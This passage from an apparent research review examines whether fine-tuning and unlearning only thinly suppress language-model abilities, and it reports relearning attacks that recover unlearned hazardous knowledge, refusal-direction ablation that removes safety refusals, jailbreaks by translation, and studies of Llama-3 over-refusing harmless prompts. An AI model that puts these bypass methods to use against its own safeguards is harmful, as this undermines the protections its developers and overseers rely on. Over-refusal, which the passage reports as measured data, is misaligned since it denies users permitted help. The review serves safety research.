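| Layered unlearning, stage 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Layered unlearning, stage 2 | −7.8 | −3 |
| Layered unlearning, then relearning B | −3 | 3 |
| Layered unlearning, then relearning A | 3 | 5.6 |

In the second stage, lowering B by 6 also lowers A by 4.8, and nothing pushes A back up because the model has already forgotten it. Relearning B undoes only that extra 4.8, so A stays forgotten. Relearning A requires a much larger change, which lifts B well above zero. This is the pattern from the plane, and one shared quantity produces it by suppressing A more deeply than B.

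Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Zephyr-7B, a chat model, using three folds of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They used an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the model's activations on such material towards a random direction. After ordinary unlearning, retraining the model on fold C brought its accuracy on fold A to 43%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining brought it to only 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on A still raised accuracy on C to 50%, and retraining on raw text instead of questions weakened the protection.

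Even before relearning, the layered model scored 15% on A, 24% on B and 33% on C, so it suppressed A most deeply. A stack of three inhibitors over A could produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show whether the model uses one mechanism or several. The three-token model is better evidence for separate mechanisms, because a difference in depth can't explain a barrier that works in both directions.

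### Overlap between the tasks

Qian and colleagues also varied how the clusters on the plane were arranged. When they assigned neighbouring clusters to the same set, so that A, B and R occupied more distinct regions, relearning one set restored much less of the other, even after ordinary unlearning. Using more clusters per set, which leaves more room for overlap, had the opposite effect. If ordinary unlearning always installed a single inhibitor for everything it suppressed, distance should have mattered less. The inhibitor hypothesis could still hold if distant clusters get separate inhibitors, but then overlap would determine how many there are.

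In Zephyr-7B, the researchers tried to separate the folds by giving each one its own random direction. Relearning still transferred between folds when the unlearning was otherwise ordinary, so the transfer evidently didn't depend only on a shared direction. The folds may have shared the part of the network that recognises hazardous material, much as the safety transformation depended on a signal that marked an input as unsafe.

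The kind of overlap matters too. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, finds that relearning works better the more the retraining data overlaps with the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests similarity in topic and in form separately. Retraining on sentences that had the same form but were about different people or things restored the forgotten answers, while retraining on sentences about the same people or things in a different form did not. Deeb and Roger's facts were independent in content, but their questions all had the same form.

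### Recovery without an inhibitor

Researchers knew about this kind of recovery long before large language models. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, credit Hinton and Sejnowski with noticing in 1986 that a network retrained on part of a forgotten set also improved on the rest. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that the effect can happen in a linear network with no inhibitor and no similarity between the facts.

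In their model, a network with n weights learns two sets of random associations, and random noise then damages the weights. Relearning n₂ associations repairs the damage along n₂ of the n dimensions in which the weights can vary. The other associations depend on all the dimensions, so their average squared error falls by a fraction

> n₂ / n

Relearning 50 associations removes half of the error on the other 50 when there are 100 weights, but only 5% when there are 1,000.

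Recovery from part of a set therefore doesn't establish that an inhibitor exists. But the formula also suggests that random damage can't be the whole explanation in a large model. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts, and Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights. The comparison is crude, but with a ratio that small, the formula would predict almost no recovery if the damage were random. The change that suppresses the facts must be concentrated in something they share.

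Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how training can produce such a change. They study ordinary forgetting, in which a model loses old facts while it learns new ones. In their simplest model, the vector that represents the subject of fact i is

> kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All the facts share μ, while each eᵢ belongs to one fact and is nearly perpendicular to the others, so the similarity between any two subjects is about α. When the model trains on new facts whose average error signal is δ̄, the internal vectors for all the old facts move in the same direction, at a rate of about −αδ̄. This shift favours the new answers and hides old answers of a different kind, but it barely changes how the old facts are arranged relative to one another.

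The researchers then removed the shift, which is the kind of intervention needed to test the inhibitor hypothesis. In a small transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores restored nearly all the hidden facts. In the language model OLMo 2 1B, removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A second kind of damage, specific to each fact, built up slowly and remained.

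If unlearning works the same way, overlap and a shared inhibitor are compatible explanations. Training would make one common change because the facts overlap, and undoing that change for some facts would undo it for all of them. Confirming this would require repeating the test on an unlearned model, because unlearning trains the model directly against the answers and so may cause more fact-specific damage than learning new facts does.

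### Watching an erased rule return

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined networks small enough that their knowledge can be read from the weights. Each two-layer network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The researchers erased one clause, retrained the network, and counted how often it recovered the clause within 60 passes through the data. Recovery meant recognising at least 80% of the examples that satisfied the clause.

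| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. After either method, the weights that encoded the erased clause pointed in almost exactly their original direction. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause, and the new network's weights did not resemble the original's in this way.

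In the first two cases, retraining on clauses that the network had never forgotten often restored the forgotten one. Between 96% and 100% of the length of the weight change lay along the line on which erasure had moved the weights, while a random change would average about 42% for a clause with four variables. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining reverses the erasure rather than finding the old solution by chance. Training on the remaining clauses evidently moves the weights back towards their original values, and layered unlearning offers no obvious protection against that.

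According to *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), successive rounds of unlearning can act through the same small set of directions in the weights, and a later round can partly cancel an earlier one. Layered unlearning partly guards against this because every stage keeps training the model to forget the earlier folds.

### Copying the outputs into another network

If unlearning leaves the old ability in the weights, copying only the model's behaviour into new weights should not transfer that ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on two controlled tasks in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one, a 100-million-parameter model learns English and Korean from about a billion tokens of each, then has to forget Korean. In the other, a 300-million-parameter model learns arithmetic, then has to forget multiplication and division but keep addition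 and subtraction.

For each task, the researchers first trained an "oracle" model without the unwanted material, to serve as the best possible target for unlearning. They then trained the original model to match the oracle's output probabilities on all the data, including Korean text or multiplication problems, until the difference almost vanished. They trained a second model in the same way, starting from random weights.

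All three models now behaved almost identically, but they relearned at different speeds. The researchers retrained each one on the forgotten material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and compared the best results. The student that began as the original model relearned quickly, while the one that began from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Since their outputs nearly matched, the difference must have come from what remained in the first student's weights.

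No oracle exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted material. It lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction. The unlearned model regained the lost ability quickly when retrained. A new model, starting from random weights and trained on the unlearned model's outputs, relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was worse at separating the two kinds of arithmetic.

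Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

> θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. (This α is unrelated to the similarity between facts.) The student then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it either regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities it should keep or has gone through the pretraining data once.

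The more of the old weights UNDO discarded, the more slowly the student relearned. For Korean the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped, but for arithmetic α had to be at least 0.55 to make much difference. At UNDO's strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

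These results suggest that the suppressed ability was in the inherited weights and that training on the outputs transferred very little of it. They don't show how many mechanisms suppressed it, because a student that copies only the outputs never acquires the ability and so needs no mechanism to inhibit it. They also don't show where in the network the ability was, because UNDO damages all the weight matrices in the same proportion.

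The range of learning rates is a strength of this study. Qian and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B at only one rate, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough rates. UNDO's advantage was less clear in Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model, which the researchers had the resources to retrain on only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining used. The model lost about five percentage points on a test of general knowledge, and UNDO's balance between resistance and usefulness was similar to that of other methods.

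Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, also note that a student that starts from the same base weights as its teacher can inherit the teacher's traits from unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student even learned a numerical prediction task this way, but only from the teacher's output probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's sampled text did worse than always guessing the average. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that hidden triggers for refusal pass to students much more readily through probabilities than through text.

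Lee and colleagues train their students on their teacher's output probabilities. Students with fresh weights relearned Korean and multiplication slowly, so little can have leaked through the outputs alone. Partly reset students still share some of the teacher's weights, which makes it harder to separate what leaked from what was never erased.

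## How far the results carry over to large language models

Jain and colleagues repeated part of their safety study on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which have more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the synthetic model. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. Each instruction pairs an operator with an operand, as the synthetic inputs do. They ran the instructions through each pretrained model and through its chat version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

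### What the Llama measurements cover

The table lists which of the synthetic findings the researchers also report for Llama.

| Finding in the synthetic model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling up the weight change moves the clusters further apart | Yes | Not reported |
| The weight change writes mostly in directions the old weights don't use | Yes | Not reported |
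| Activations for unsafe inputs leave the original space more than those for safe ones | Yes | Not reported |
| The weight change responds mainly to unsafe inputs | Not reported | Not reported |
| The output becomes less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Successful disguises resemble safe inputs internally | Not reported | Not reported |

The clusters are the most convincing result. The pretrained models didn't form them when given the same prompts, so the difference in meaning between bombs and bicycles can't be the whole explanation. But the prompts were easier to tell apart than the synthetic ones. Of the five unsafe examples printed, four have a verb that indicates harm by itself (hijack, steal, injure and poison). Only "design" appears in both the safe and the unsafe examples, so the test is weak evidence of whether Llama combines operator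 and operand the way the synthetic model had to.

A bigger problem with the weight comparison is that it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the researchers subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat weights. The difference reflects everything Meta did after pretraining, including teaching the model to hold a conversation, and safety training may account for only a small part of it. In the synthetic study, a control model that only learned to follow instructions changed much less in new directions, but there is no such control for Llama-2.

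High values are also less remarkable than they look, for the same reason as in the small model. Llama-2 7B's MLPs expand a vector of 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so even a random direction would lie mostly outside the space of outputs the old weights can produce. The sine of its angle to that space would be about 0.79.

The last three rows of the table contain the explanation for why jailbreaks work, but nobody has checked it in Llama. In the researchers' example conversations, Llama-2 70B chat refused to help design a bomb, but complied when they translated the request into Kannada or mixed it with a harmless one. These examples, which inspired the synthetic disguises, show that real models have the same weakness, but they don't establish that the cause is the same.

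### Earlier studies of fine-tuned language models

Several studies from 2024 had already found that fine-tuning makes limited changes to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues examined entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where a text has put each object, and concluded that fine-tuning improved the model's existing mechanism rather than replacing it. In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, Lin (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a decision task adapted from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model depended heavily on its pretrained representations, while a copy trained from scratch developed a more specialised solution.

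These two studies show reuse, which is weaker than wrapping. Neither study trained its model to suppress an existing capability. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues, is closer to the counting experiments because it concerns training against a behaviour. They used DPO to make a model less toxic and found that it learned to bypass the regions of its activation space that had produced toxic text. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues removed a small share of a chat model's weights, which eliminated much of its safety behaviour but preserved most of its usefulness. This result resembles that of removing a few neurons from the wrapped counters, and is probably the best early evidence that safety training can be thin.

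### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

Studies of chat models directly test Jain and colleagues' warning that a customer might remove a safety wrapper by accident. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 5.8% of 240 harmful requests. After all three tasks, the rate averaged 33.5% across the orders, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%. Mistral-7B started at 52.1% and rose to 68.7%.

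Learning to summarise German news seems unlikely to teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the model must have kept most of the relevant knowledge through its safety training, as the wrapper account predicts. The result doesn't show how small the safety mechanism is, since further training could also weaken a large one.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is overcautious, and before fine-tuning it refused 72.4% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. After ordinary fine-tuning, it refused only 12.3% of them. This 60-point drop was much larger than the 28-point rise in harmful answers. We would expect this pattern if refusal depended on one graded signal and fine-tuning had weakened the signal or raised the threshold, because borderline prompts would get through first and the model would still refuse most of the plainly harmful ones. The unsafe cluster in the synthetic model suggested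 the same kind of signal, since one direction accounted for most of the variation.

Some kinds of further training do more damage than others. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, after removing any questions about safety. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training on either dataset. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less. They conclude that the harm comes from new content or formatting rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

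Another possible reason is that a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them produces small gradients and barely changes the weights. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the data's novelty from the effect of the size of the weight change. It is also unclear how much safety training the models had, because the paper calls them instruction-tuned but gives the names of the base versions. After four passes through one dataset, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the random seed, so small differences between single runs in this field mean little.

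### One refusal direction or several

If safety training adds a thin wrapper, a small intervention should disable it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a single direction r. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

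> x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. This result is the most direct evidence from real models that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper, because it comes from an intervention and covers a wide range of model sizes.

However, refusal doesn't always stay this simple. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared ordinary fine-tuning with two ways of protecting safety, both of which mixed 500 examples into the data for each task. One method trained the model on written refusals and on helpful answers to harmless prompts. The other trained it to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. The researchers then found each model's own refusal direction and removed it. The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over three task orders.

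| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals that disappear without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 69% |
| Three tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Tasks and written refusals | 1.2% | 24.9% | 6% |
| Tasks and matching the original outputs | 4.9% | 4.5% | 71% |

(The harmless prompts here come from an easier set than the one above.)

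After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused less often, but its remaining refusals still depended on much the same direction. The mechanism seems to have weakened without changing much in kind. After training on written refusals, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, and removing the direction had little effect. A single direction at the place the researchers examined no longer produced the refusals.

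The experiment covered only one layer and one token position, so a single direction could still control refusal somewhere else. The method also relies on the model treating harmless prompts differently from harmful ones, and the model trained on written refusals rejected a quarter of the harmless prompts, which makes the contrast less clear. Even so, the drop from 69% to 6% is large, and repeating the training with other random seeds gave a similar gap. More safety training can evidently produce a thicker or more redundant mechanism. In Mistral, removing the direction eliminated only 42% of refusals even before fine-tuning, so the mechanism's thickness also depends on the model.

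Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that fine-tuning can damage the refusal mechanism itself. They describe refusal with a small set of k directions instead of one, and find the set again at intervals while they fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. If the columns of B₀ are the original directions and those of B_t the later ones, the drift is

> 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*

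The last term adds up the singular values of the product. Drift is 0 when the two sets span the same space and 1 when they are perpendicular. Ten examples were enough to make both drift and the rate of harmful answers rise steadily. Harmful prompts also activated the original directions less and less.

The weaker activation is consistent with a thin wrapper that no longer triggers, but the drift suggests a wider change. Some of the drift may be an artefact, because refusal directions are harder to locate in a model that has nearly stopped refusing. Asif and Amiri also designed a training method that penalises changes along the original refusal directions but allows changes along others. Models trained this way learned their new tasks and stayed about as safe as the originals. If protecting a few directions is enough to preserve refusal, refusal probably depends on a fairly small part of the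 model's activity, even if that part is easy to damage.

### Damage to other abilities

In the counting models, the same change hid the old ability and produced the new answers. Fine-tuning a language model can also harm abilities unrelated to the new task. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Thirteen of them got substantially worse on at least one benchmark. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%.

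They then repaired the models without any training. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights and split it into components by singular value decomposition. They kept the components with singular values above a cut-off and set the rest to zero. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. If the values were 10, 6, 1.2, 1 and 0.9, the cut-off would be about 3.4, and only the first two components would be kept.

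On average, the filter reversed 81% of the damage, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. In the three Llama models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, the filter also reversed 59% to 100% of that decline, although it used no safety data.

Abro and Tahir infer that the new skill is in the few strong components and the damage is in the many weak ones, which they regard as noise left over from training. If they are right, most of this damage is not a wrapper, because it is neither localised nor part of the new behaviour. The evidence for their explanation is moderate. Simply averaging the old and new weights reversed 76% of the damage, so much of the repair may come from making the change smaller. The filter had a clearer advantage in keeping improvements on other benchmarks, preserving 73% of the gains against 56% for averaging. In OLMo 2 1B, however,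 Palit and colleagues brought back most of the forgotten facts by removing the single strongest component, so forgetting can evidently come from either the strong or the weak components.

The repair also needs the pretrained weights, and removing most of the weight change moves the model back towards them. The recovered ability could therefore come from the old weights rather than from anything the fine-tuned model had kept. A probe or a short period of retraining would help distinguish these possibilities. Either test would be particularly interesting for the mathematics score, because a model trained to give short medical answers might just have stopped writing out its working.

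*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked how circuits, the sets of components and connections that a model uses for a task, changed during fine-tuning. The share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components, and both changed less as training went on. A ratio of nearly two could arise without any rewiring, because a connection disappears from a circuit whenever the component at either end does. If 10% of components dropped out at random, about 19% of connections would go with them. Only the excess above that ratio is evidence that fine-tuning keeps components and rewires them.

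### Where the synthetic tasks differ from real fine-tuning

Every prompt in the counting experiments begins with a token that names the task. A wrapper can use that token as a switch, and the experiments with alternative tokens suggest that it sometimes does. Requests to a chat model have no such marker, so the model has to recognise from ordinary language when to behave differently. Llama-3's refusals of harmless prompts show that it has learned to refuse based on a loose resemblance to dangerous requests instead of a precise condition. A wrapper could still be thin, because the pretrained model may already do most of the recognition, but it would be much harder to predict which prompts would trigger it than in the synthetic models.

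The counting models also answer with a single token, so changing one output is enough to hide an ability. This matters less for refusals than it might seem, because a model that has started to refuse or comply tends to continue. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, earlier work by Qi and colleagues found that safety training is fragile because its effects are concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. The synthetic safety study also used longer answers, though its refusals just repeated one token.

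For reasoning, the length of the answer matters more. If a solution has 50 points at which the model can go wrong, lowering the model's reliability at each from 99.9% to 95% reduces the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 8%. A small, diffuse disturbance can then look like the loss of an ability, and one-token tasks can't reveal this kind of failure.

Some of the findings also appear in larger models. The clusters appear in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion. Deeb and Roger recovered most unlearned facts from an 8-billion-parameter model, and layered unlearning gave similar one-way protection in Zephyr-7B. It is less certain whether large models have room to keep their old abilities. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, models ran out of room somewhere between 20 and 17,000 pretraining tokens per parameter. Llama-3.1-8B was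 trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which falls within that range.

The counting models learn one narrow task in fine-tuning, whereas developers train chat models on many tasks together and customers may then add more. The effects of successive tasks don't simply add up. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, science questions raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders that put them last. Fine-tuning on one task can also help or hurt performance on others. Of the 126 benchmark results that Abro and Tahir collected, 55 improved by at least three points and 30 fell by that much. A wrapper that only adjusts the answer to one task would not have such broad effects, so even narrow fine-tuning must change something that many tasks share, which could be as simple as the format of the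 answers.

Low learning rates are probably the most realistic feature of the synthetic experiments. Fraser and colleagues used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while one set of 8-billion-parameter models had peak pretraining rates of 0.002 and 0.003, 100 to 150 times higher. That ratio is well within the range that Jain and colleagues consider normal for fine-tuning, but it is only a rough guide because Fraser and colleagues used LoRA rather than ordinary fine-tuning. Their training was also short, at about 1,140 steps compared with 10,000 in the counting experiments. Small steps and short training both favour minor changes, yet their models still became less safe. A low learning rate may preserve what a model learned in pretraining but not a refusal mechanism that was a small, late addition.

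The synthetic wrapper studies do not use reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among four common safety methods but test only the other three. Meta used it to train Llama-2 chat, where the clusters also appear, so at least the clusters can form in a model trained this way.

Research on larger models suggests that reinforcement learning may damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares how well the two methods preserve a model's circuits, cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning kept pretrained abilities more intact. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mainly restores general abilities that the supervised stage had harmed. Both the loss and the recovery came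 from changes in the directions of the weight matrices' components, while the strengths of those components stayed stable. The recovery looks much like revival, but this finding describes the matrices as a whole and doesn't identify a small part that someone could remove.

Reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can do. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys its use for mathematical reasoning and reports that about a third of the work explicitly found an increase in the range of problems models could solve given many attempts. The gains were most reliable when a program could check the answers and the starting model had some ability at the task but was not close to perfect. The wrapper account explains little about these cases because it concerns what happens to abilities the model already has.

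### Predictions from small models to larger ones

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), by Allen-Zhu, tests on an unusually large scale whether toy tasks can predict anything about large models. It concerns model design, not fine-tuning, but it checks predictions from small synthetic experiments against 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu trained each model from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text.

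The predictions came from Part 4.1 (2025), which used models with fewer than 100 million parameters and five artificial tasks. One task measures how many links in a chain a model can follow without generating intermediate steps. The other four test how much it can follow in parallel, how many facts it can store, whether it can calculate with stored facts, and whether it can learn a grammar like the one in the counting experiments. Each task isolates a single skill and comes with as much training data as a model needs to learn it.

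The main proposal was the Canon layer, a cheap addition that lets each position in the text receive information directly from the three before it. If h_t is the vector at position t, the layer computes

> h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3}

The w's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Allen-Zhu also compared transformers with linear models, which replace attention over the whole text with a fixed-size memory. Gated linear attention is a simple linear model, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 are more elaborate.

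| Prediction from models under 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within the noise | Confirmed |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from the text | Some evidence | Confirmed |
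| Linear models learn to follow chains of facts more slowly than transformers | All models fail | No model reliably beats guessing |

The retrieval result shows how specific the predictions could be. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right over 97% of the time, while the best linear model of that size was right only 68% of the time. The linear models had matched or beaten the ordinary transformer on standard benchmarks.

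The last prediction remains untested because the models did too poorly to show which design learns faster. Allen-Zhu tried to measure it by giving models three people's birth years, telling them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asking for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared once the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

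These results support the method behind the counting experiments. Small artificial tasks revealed differences that did not show up in a much larger experiment on natural text, and still larger experiments then confirmed most of them. A failure to find wrappers in a medium-sized language model would therefore not necessarily refute the synthetic results, because the test might be too insensitive. This argument needs care because it could excuse any failed prediction. Allen-Zhu was able to address that concern by training larger models, where the expected differences did appear.

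The success of the architecture predictions is not direct evidence about wrappers. Allen-Zhu tested every model before any fine-tuning, to keep the effects of later training out of the comparison. The predictions also concern which design performs better, while the wrapper claim concerns the internal mechanism. A ranking can hold at both scales even if the models solve their tasks by different mechanisms. The wrapper claim also depends on choices that the architecture experiments don't involve, such as the planted correlation, and nobody knows how often real fine-tuning data contains such a shortcut.

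The closest connection is Allen-Zhu's advice that a model should have its basic skills before post-training starts. He bases this partly on an earlier controlled experiment with a model pretrained only on error-free math solutions. The model could not learn to correct mistakes through LoRA fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. This is consistent with the idea that brief fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, but it doesn't show whether those abilities remain intact afterward.

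Researchers could run a comparable test of the wrapper account by checking the counting models' predictions in language models whose pretraining data is known. For example, a suppressed ability should return faster if the fine-tuning data had rewarded the model for reusing it, and more slowly after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. Allen-Zhu has released 16 of his transformers and their training recipes, so researchers wouldn't have to pay for the pretraining.
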